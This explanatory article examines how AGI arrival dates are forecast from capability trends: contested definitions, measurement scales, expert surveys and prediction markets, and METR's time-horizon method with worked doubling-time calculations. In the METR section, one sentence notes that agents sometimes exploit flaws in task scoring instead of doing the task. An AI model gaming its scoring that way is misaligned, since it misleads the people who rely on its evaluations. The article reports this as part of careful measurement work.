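# Forecasting AGI from capability trends without an agreed way to measure AGI

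## What does a forecast of AGI need to measure?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across the range of cognitive abilities, unlike a system that only plays chess or translates text. Writers disagree about which abilities to include, which people to compare against, and how close the match has to be. Researchers, companies and governments still want to know when AGI will arrive. To predict this, many forecasters extend a trend of rising test results to the year when it reaches a level they take to mean AGI.

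Forecasting AGI from capability trends depends on knowing how far today's systems are from AGI, and the field has no agreed way to measure that distance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, starts from the observation that "there is no clear framework for measuring progress toward it".

### Origin of the term

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about molecular manufacturing and future arms races. Gubrud used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation.

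The term spread by another route. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-wrote the DeepMind paper, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. (Burnell and colleagues date the suggestion to 2001.) In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls liking that the name echoed the "g factor", the general mental ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. He also concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence means.

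Gubrud's paper already contains a trend forecast. Citing the roboticist Hans Moravec, Gubrud predicted from "simple extrapolations of the growth of computer power" that computers would match human brains, at the same cost, within a few decades. But earlier in the paper, Gubrud expected real AI systems to develop in unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence. If they do, it is hard to say what milestone computers would reach by matching the brain.

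Nearly thirty years later, people still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to a report reproduced in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). ARC Prize, the organisation behind one of the tests on which Astra had done best, said it was not claiming the model was AGI, according to the Chinese commentator 吴 (2026) in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions. By other definitions, AI systems still lack essential faculties. This disagreement is about a system that already exists, so better forecasting would not have settled it.

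### The parts of a forecast

The method works for a kettle. Suppose a thermometer in the water reads 40°C and rises by 10 degrees a minute. The *target* is boiling water. The *indicator*, the quantity whose trend the forecaster extends, is the temperature. Its *rate of change* is 10 degrees a minute, and the *threshold*, the value at which the target counts as reached, is 100°C at sea level. The *date* is six minutes from now, because the temperature has 60 degrees left to rise at 10 degrees a minute.

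A trend-based forecast of AGI has the same five parts. The target is AGI under some definition. The indicator is often a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, though it can also be something like METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe how research groups such as Epoch AI and METR track these quantities, along with the computing power that developers spend on training, and then extend the trends. (Their survey of the field, for the research organisation RAND, is itself a product of the period: language models drafted most of the text and the human authors checked it.)

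Temperature is a reliable indicator of when a kettle will boil because water at sea-level pressure boils at 100°C. No comparable law connects a test score to general intelligence, and Sarma and colleagues call that relationship unclear. They report scores on MMLU, a benchmark of questions from 57 academic and professional subjects. GPT-3 answered about 44% correctly in 2020. By 2024, several leading models exceeded 86%, within a few points of the roughly 90% estimated for human experts, but the debate about AGI continued.

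A firmer comparison with people requires a human baseline, not just an estimate. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues want the people to have the same instructions as the AI system, the same worked examples if there are any, the same answer format and the same access to outside tools. If only one side may use a search engine, the gap between their scores partly reflects the search engine.

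### Thermometers and exam marks

The kettle calculation also requires the step from 40 to 50 degrees to represent the same difference in temperature as the step from 90 to 100. Not every scale has equal steps. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946) sorted scales by how much information their numbers convey, and three of his types matter for forecasting.

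An ordinal scale gives only order. Geologists rank minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, and a mineral at 4 is harder than one at 3, but the ranks don't show whether the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 8 to 9. Any renumbering that keeps the order would work equally well. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. Celsius and Fahrenheit are the usual examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C. In Fahrenheit the same two objects are at 140 and 86 degrees, so the first number is no longer twice the second. A ratio scale has a true zero, which makes "twice as much" meaningful. Length, duration and temperature in kelvins are all measured on ratio scales. In kelvins the two objects are at about 333 and 303, so the hotter one is about a tenth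 hotter.

Exam marks are harder to classify. A student with 80 correct answers out of 100 has answered twice as many questions correctly as a student with 40, so the marks form a ratio scale as a count of correct answers, but as a measure of knowledge they show little beyond the fact that the first student knows more. If the examiner replaces ten easy questions with ten hard ones, the gap between the two marks can change although neither student has learned or forgotten anything. A later version of Stevens's classification, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as ordinal, alongside the hardness of minerals. Linacre (1994), in *Measurement Theory*, also treats scored answers as ordinal and obtains equal units only by using a statistical model.

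Benchmark scores have the same problem as exam marks, in that equal gaps in score may not be equal gaps in ability. Stevens accepted that psychologists usefully assess intelligence on "ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales", and that treating ranks as quantities often leads to fruitful results. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using Stevens's typology as a guide to analysing data. A forecaster can therefore draw a line through benchmark scores, but the resulting date depends on an assumption about the size of the steps between scores, which the scores do not supply.

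### The missing baseline

Forecasters have not agreed on the three things they need to measure progress towards AGI: what quantity to measure, what scale to use, and what human performance to compare it with.

Forecasts of AGI have tracked different quantities. Gubrud's used computing power for a given cost, while present-day forecasters use benchmark scores, lengths of task or composites of many tests, and these don't necessarily move together. Even the same model can get very different scores on the same test. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in an unfamiliar environment and leaves it to work out the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in ARC Prize's standard set-up, but 99.9% when it ran inside OpenAI's own software, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. 吴 regards the lower score as closer to the ability of the model alone, and the higher one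 as that of a complete, specially optimised system. Burnell and colleagues would test the complete system because that is what people will use, though they admit that this is a little like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

Even if forecasters agreed on one test and one set-up, the scores would only rank systems. A score of 70 would be better than 60, but how much of the remaining distance to AGI those ten points covered would depend on which questions the test's designers happened to include.

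Researchers also disagree about which humans to compare AI with. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. Sarma and colleagues collect several definitions of AGI, one of which sets the bar at a typical human in most professions and another at the best human professionals in virtually every cognitive task. They add that when benchmarks do come with human scores, those scores are often not collected with the rigour and transparency that a reliable comparison needs. Goertzel, whom Musser interviewed, thinks that "the human level is an arbitrary point". That is fair as a remark about intelligence, but an arbitrary point can still be useful if everybody uses the same one and can find it again, as they can find the zero of the Celsius scale with ice and water.

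### One trend, four dates

A made-up example shows how much these gaps can matter. Suppose the best AI system scored 20 on some test two years ago and scores 40 today. One forecaster counts a score of 60 as AGI, and another requires 90. Each could assume that the score will keep rising by 10 points a year or that it will keep doubling every two years.

On the straight line, the wait in years is (threshold − 40) ÷ 10. With constant doubling, it is 2 × log₂(threshold ÷ 40), or two years for each remaining doubling.

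| | "AGI" at 60 | "AGI" at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 years | 5 years |
| Constant doubling | 1 year 2 months | 2 years 4 months |

All four dates come from the same two measurements, but the earliest and latest are three years and ten months apart. Raising the threshold from 60 to 90 delays the forecast by three years if scores rise in a straight line but by only 14 months if they keep doubling, so the effect of the threshold depends on the assumed trend.

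An extra measurement halfway between the two tests might do little to show which curve is right. The straight line passes through 30 there and the doubling curve through 28.3, a difference that could easily disappear in the noise of a real benchmark. If the test has a maximum of 100, the doubling curve reaches it in about two years and eight months, so the curve has to bend before then, and the forecaster must also guess where.

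The choice of scale can change the forecast dates even when the systems stay the same. Suppose the test's designers add 20 marks to every score. The two readings become 40 and 60, and the thresholds become 80 and 110. The straight line still gives two years and five years, because adding a constant doesn't change the differences between scores. But the score has now grown by half instead of doubling, and continued growth at that rate gives about 17 months and three years, instead of 14 and 28 months. A forecast of constant doubling therefore needs a true zero, meaning a score that represents no ability, and few benchmarks have one that anyone would defend.

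Adding free marks doesn't change the dates a straight line predicts, but squaring the scores does. If the designers report the square of each score, so that 20 becomes 400 and 40 becomes 1,600, every system keeps its rank. The thresholds become 3,600 and 8,100, and a straight line through the squared scores reaches the first after three years and four months and the second after ten years and ten months. This moves the later date by almost six years. Physicists could object to squaring temperatures because they have independent grounds for treating degrees as equal steps, but a forecaster whose test only ranks systems has no such grounds for preferring the original marks.

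### Uncertainty that a perfect measure would leave

AI forecasts would still carry plenty of uncertainty if everyone agreed on how to measure AGI, because progress could slow. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and that growth depends on continued investment and a supply of chips. They list a technical plateau, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation as possible causes of a long stagnation. Researchers also disagree about whether AGI will require new ideas or just larger versions of existing designs.

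A thought experiment separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If the forecaster in the invented example had a complete and accurate list of the test's scores for the next twenty years, doubts about chips, money and ideas would no longer make the future scores uncertain. The forecaster would know what day the best system will reach 60 and what day it will reach 90, but still wouldn't know which, if either, marks the arrival of AGI. With a perfect measure of AGI instead of the list, the forecaster would know exactly how far today's best system is from AGI, but not what the measure will read next year.

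Better measurement would probably not make forecasters agree. Sarma and colleagues find that substantial disagreement remains even when people use the same definition and have the same information, and that colleagues with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data. But uncertainty about when AI will reach a threshold and uncertainty about which threshold is right need different treatment in a forecast. A range of years for reaching a score of 60 may be wide enough to allow for a slump in investment or a breakthrough in design, but it does not account for the possibility that the right threshold is 90.

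## How much does the definition of AGI change the predicted date?

The best evidence that wording changes the predicted date comes from a survey in which two similar-sounding questions produced answers 69 years apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports predictions made in October 2023 by 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. Those predictions are out of date, since AI has changed a great deal in three years. The survey is still useful as an experiment on wording, because its designers often randomly assigned respondents to different versions of a question.

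### Every task and every occupation

One question was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labour", which arrives when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents were told to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

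Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three pairs, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year was 2047 for every task (1,714 respondents) and 2116 for every occupation (774 respondents). The two forecasts were much closer at 10%, which they reached in 2027 and 2037 respectively.

Forecasts that put full automation of labour later than HLMI have the order backwards. If machines can do every task, they can do every task in every job, including a surgeon's. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and should be at least as likely by any given year. Choosing between tasks and fitting them together are also tasks, so this holds even though a job involves more than doing each task separately.

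Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap, which also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. They point out that the questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents to the other question first predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may well have led them to give a later date for all jobs. Because the definition, the assumption and the earlier questions all differed, nobody can say how many of the 69 years are due to the definition alone.

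In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues say the date for full automation is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have read the question that way, but the survey instructed them not to count deployment. One chapter of the review also wrongly defines the survey's HLMI as machines that match a typical person in most professions. That definition comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and it describes a far easier target. If the 2023 survey had used it, the difference in difficulty would largely explain the 69-year gap.

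The form of the question changed the forecasts even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents received probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the years, while the other half received years and gave the probabilities. For HLMI, the first group's forecast reached 50% in 17 years and the second group's in 34.

The survey also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues extended that progress at a constant rate, and the median projection reached human level in 19 years. When asked for forecasts directly, respondents put HLMI 24 years away and full automation of labour 93 years away.

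### A more exact definition

A more recent survey defines the outcome to be forecast in much greater detail. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with a group of "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the forecasts they made between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

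To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform an employee at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The human standard is performance in 2025, so workers who become more productive by using AI do not raise it.

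The panellists estimated the probability that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they would expect this to happen if it happens this century. The median estimates were 80% and 2050 among experts, and 80% and 2047 among superforecasters.

The condition makes the experts' 2050 date earlier than the date when AGI has an even chance overall. If we treat the two expert medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%. That forecast is 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057.

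That is ten years later than the HLMI date from 2023, although the panel's target looks easier in most respects. It leaves out physical work and allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job and cost five times as much as a human. Only the comparison with the 90th percentile is clearly demanding. The difference in dates may be due to the surveys' different respondents and methods, but it is still a reason not to assume that a stricter definition always comes with a later date.

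Even when a forecast has a precise definition, a description of it can use a different one. A footnote to the institute's article describes the target as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In a profession with a million members, 100,000 people are at or above the 90th percentile, and very few of them are the best in the world.

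### Questions that somebody has to settle

Metaculus, a website that scores public forecasts for accuracy, settles its questions with named tests rather than a panel's opinion in 2099. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the criteria for Metaculus's question about the "first general AI system", which require a single piece of software to reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test. The judges in such a test exchange text, images and audio with the system and try to show that it isn't human. Longterm Wiki lists the other requirements as robotic abilities and high scores on both MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional questions, and APPS, a benchmark of programming problems.

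In late October 2026, the median forecast for this question was 8 November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The median forecast for a separate question about a "weakly general" system was 3 September 2027.

The 2030 date is about twenty years earlier than the expert panel's, even though the panel's definition doesn't require robotics. A plausible explanation from Sarma and colleagues is that a platform has to choose criteria someone can verify, which makes its definition narrower and usually easier to meet. According to Longterm Wiki, a system could pass every Metaculus test and still not act independently enough to replace human workers.

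The last of the nine forecasts in *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Neither the list nor the summary of it in *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, defines AGI. The State of AI Report (2026) says that every prediction should have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline", but this one has a deadline and no threshold. Other predictions on the list are more specific. One is that an AI agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, without an upgrade to the underlying model.

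Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will be able to grade the AGI 2027 forecast, and contrasts it with the expert panel's. The grade depends heavily on the definition of AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says AGI is already here by the consultancy's August 2025 definition, which is software that pursues goals on its own across many domains, learns new skills, works with people and machines, and builds its own tools. The 2027 forecast came true before its deadline by that standard, but it is probably decades early by the expert panel's.

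The report's forecasters grade their own predictions, so they will have to pick a standard after seeing what happened. They had the same problem with a 2018 prediction that deep learning would continue to dominate discussion without major alternatives appearing. A year later they marked it as partly correct, adding that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this".

### Kinds of definition

Sarma and colleagues collect eight definitions of AGI and related milestones, most of which fall into three groups. *Cognitive equivalence* means that a system matches a person's mental abilities, as in one framework that scores systems on ten cognitive domains. *Economic substitution* means that a system can do people's work. This group includes both questions in the 2023 survey, as well as the 2026 panel's. *Large-scale impact* means that AI has transformed society. This is usually called "transformative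 AI", which originally meant AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often use a numerical threshold instead, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth.

Some milestones don't fit neatly into any of these groups. The AI Futures Project, for example, forecasts when AI will be able to take over the coding at an AI company. Metaculus's list of tests mixes academic questions, which resemble a test of cognitive ability, with programming problems, which resemble work.

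| Forecast | What counts as arrival | Middle date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile employees at 90% of tasks in every non-physical job | 2050, if this century |
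| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if this century |
| Metaculus, general AI, 2026 | One system passes a Turing test, robotics tests and two benchmarks | November 2030 |
| State of AI Report, 2026 | Not stated | 2027 |

Only the first two rows come close to isolating the effect of wording. In the other rows, the forecasters or the year of the forecast changed along with the definition.

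These forecasts don't cover large-scale impact, which could come long after the first capable system. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, organisations put it to use, and society measurably changes. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity across manufacturing took another two to four decades to rise. AI may spread faster, since companies can distribute software almost instantly, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Even so, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

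The order of the other two groups is less certain. AI systems have uneven abilities, so one that could do most office work might still lack something that a definition based on human cognition requires, such as good long-term memory. In that case economic substitution would come first. The reverse could happen if a system matched an educated adult in every faculty but cost too much to employ.

### Disagreement about a fixed target

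Forecasters give different dates even when they answer the same question, so differing definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The target is measured on METR's time-horizon benchmark, which leaves little room for disagreement about what counts as reaching it.

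Experts also disagree. In 2025, the same panel considered whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These problems are a short list of famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward for solving each one. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%, even though mathematicians have well-established ways to check a proof and everyone was working from the same list of problems. The panellists also took care over their answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers.

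Predicted dates also change when the question stays the same. The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in early 2025, June 2033 that October, and November 2030 a year later. The criteria had not changed, so the forecasters were reacting to news about AI. Manifold, where people bet with play money, runs a market on the same criteria and has shown an expected year of about 2036. Part of that difference arises because an expected year is an average, and a small chance of a very late date raises an average more than a median.

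FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tried to control for differing definitions by comparing prominent forecasters' dates under a single definition of AGI, which is AI that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch concedes that attributing this definition to some of the forecasters is "a bit of a stretch", so the comparison is imperfect. But two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in early 2026, after rapid progress at the AI company Anthropic. These changes are consistent with the forecasters responding to evidence rather than disagreeing about what AGI means.

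Sarma and colleagues say the largest factual dispute is whether developers can reach AGI by giving present designs more computing power and data. People who think so tend to expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. They point out that performance has improved predictably as models have grown by several orders of magnitude, and see no reason for this to stop. Others think the designs need targeted improvements and expect AGI in the mid-2030s or 2040s. More sceptical people think today's systems lack something fundamental and expect AGI in the 2050s or later. Turing Award winner Yann LeCun argues that current language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan.

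These positions are more than twenty years apart, and a shared definition would leave most of that gap in place. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* illustrates what people in this debate argue about. The evidence it cites includes the growth of AI companies' revenue, METR's measurements, a breakthrough in mathematics and AI's continuing difficulty in running a business, none of which depends on the definition of AGI.

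Forecasters who agree on a definition of AGI can still disagree about a fact and have no measurement that would show which of them is right. For example, Sarma and colleagues think that seeing whether larger models improve on genuinely new kinds of task, or only on variations of what they have already seen, would settle the dispute over scaling. But they also say that designing a test to distinguish the two is a significant unsolved problem.

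### Is AGI worth forecasting?

One option is to stop forecasting AGI. Sarma and colleagues partly support this view, describing AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. They suggest that governments ask how to prepare for a range of futures instead of when AGI will arrive. Some of the most serious dangers could arise before AGI, because a system could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons without being generally intelligent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already tie their safety rules to particular dangerous capabilities. A forecast of when AI will reach one of those capabilities is easier to check than a forecast of AGI, and more directly useful to a government deciding what to do.

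This is a strong case for also forecasting other things, but a weaker one for no longer forecasting AGI. Some of AI's consequences depend on how broad its abilities are. A worker whose job disappears can move to another occupation if AI is good at only a few of them, and forecasters can't tell from a list of separate milestones when that option will run out. Planners also need some idea of how long they have. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought remained. The Forecasting Research Institute's question would be just as useful to planners without the word "AGI", as long as it kept its two conditions.

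A more modest defence is that changes in a forecast can be informative even if the date itself is not. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, so researchers had come to expect faster progress whichever question they answered. Sarma and colleagues find the same shift towards earlier dates across several methods and call it robust. But between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060, while the date for full automation moved 28 years later, from 2136 to 2164.

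## How is a capability trend turned into a date?

Most of the forecasts above came from asking people for a year, but a trend forecaster calculates one, usually from METR's 50% *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. METR, an AI testing organisation, introduced the measure in March 2025. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

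### Measuring a time horizon

The first step is to collect tasks of very different lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the longer tasks, which takes eight hours, is to make a tool for testing financial trades run much faster without changing what it does.

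Next, people attempt the tasks while being timed. METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience, who made more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

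These people were new to the projects they worked on, and newcomers take much longer. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. An hour on METR's scale is therefore closer to an hour of work by a new freelancer than by an experienced employee.

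AI agents then attempt the same tasks. An agent is a model with software that lets it run commands and use tools. In the original study, each agent tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. METR also looks for attempts in which an agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

The fourth step is to fit a curve to each agent's results:

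p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In this formula, p is the probability that the agent completes a task and t is the task's length in human time. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's record, where h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), or one half, so h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

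Setting p to 0.8 in the same curve and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h ÷ 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a ratio of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that value, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour has about a 97% chance of completing a one-minute task, 80% for a 12-minute task, 20% for a five-hour task and 14% for an eight-hour task.

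Those percentages are averages over very different tasks. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons:

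log₂ h = a + b × release date

A straight line on this scale means horizons double at regular intervals. Because log₂ h rises by 1 whenever h doubles, the doubling time is 1 ÷ b. Horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, which is between 11 and 12 doublings in a little over six years. The line through all the leading models gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

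METR revised its tasks in January 2026, increasing the total to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares doubling times on the old and new task sets.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 196 days (6.4 months), with original results for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 131 days (4.3 months) |
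| Since 2024 | 109 days (3.6 months) | 89 days (2.9 months) |

The calculations below use three of METR's doubling times: the original 7 months, 4.3 months for models since 2023 on the revised tasks, and 3.6 months for models since 2024 on the original tasks. Much of the drop from 7 to 4.3 months comes from leaving out models released before 2023, and some comes from changing the tasks. The revised tasks lowered METR's time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Lowering the estimates for earlier models and raising them for later ones makes the trend line steeper, even though the models are the same.

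A forecast depends heavily on which of these doubling times it uses. Horizons grow about 3.3-fold in a year if they double every seven months, 7-fold if they double every 4.3 months, and 10-fold if they double every 3.6 months.

For any given set of models, the doubling time is still more reliable than the horizons. If METR's tasks happen to be unusually hard for AI given their length, every model's horizon comes out too short, but the slope of the line hardly changes. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) tested this by allowing for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks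 to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

### Calculating the date

Once a forecaster has a starting horizon and a doubling time, the wait for any longer horizon is

wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ starting horizon)

Suppose the best system had a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026. This round number is illustrative but plausible, since METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, was about 12 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough.

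A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times the starting horizon, or 3.4 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times the starting horizon, or 7.0 doublings.

| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 months (March 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |
| 4.3 months | 15 months (June 2027) | 30 months (September 2028) |
| 3.6 months | 12 months (March 2027) | 25 months (April 2028) |

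Each entry is the date when the best system would have an even chance of completing software tasks of that length, if the trend continued. It is a date for AGI only if the forecaster has separate grounds for treating the ability to complete tasks of that length as AGI. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their target partly because new employees begin to be useful to a company after about a month. They also cite AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would surpass humans at founding start-ups and making scientific discoveries. But Kwa and colleagues note that their forecast covers only software and research tasks, while Ngo's argument concerns tasks in general.

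If the true starting horizon was eight hours instead of 16, every date in the table moves later by exactly one doubling time, however distant the target. An error in the doubling time, by contrast, shifts the date more for more distant targets. The fastest and slowest rates give dates about a year apart for a target of one working month and about two years apart for a target of one working year.

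The starting horizon can still matter a lot. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, or 13 months at the fastest of the three rates and about 25 at the slowest. Requiring 80% reliability has a similar but smaller effect. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, reaching any given length takes another 2.3 doublings, or between 8 and 16 months.

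In 2025, Kwa and colleagues made the same calculation from their original trend. Their central date for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, with an 80% confidence interval about two years wide, but they warned that the interval left out most of their uncertainty, including possible changes in the trend. The table's dates are all earlier, and even the seven-month rate gives March 2028, because a 16-hour horizon in March 2026 is already well above the line they fitted.

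For November 2026, eight months after the starting point, the same calculation gives horizons of about 35, 58 and 75 hours at the three rates, all far above the 16-hour limit. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure", referring to those capabilities. Some forecasters instead estimate new models' horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks.

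In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares such estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that, at 80% reliability, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work grew as fast as the benchmark trend, they would reach any given length about 18 months later if horizons double every 3.6 months, and almost three years later if they double every seven months. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continued, the delay would keep getting longer.

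### Will horizons keep doubling at the same rate?

The simplest reason to expect regular doubling is that it fits past data well. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity by a fixed date. METR also rejects the logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off. Growth in horizons has shown no sign of slowing, and until it does, tiny differences in the data can lead to very different predictions of where the curve will flatten.

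Other sets of tasks show exponential growth too. Kwa and colleagues rated METR's longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as limited resources or a changing environment. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved about as fast on them as on the less messy ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, horizons doubled about every 70 days, but the researchers suspect this overstates the growth because the time estimates for the easiest problems are too short.

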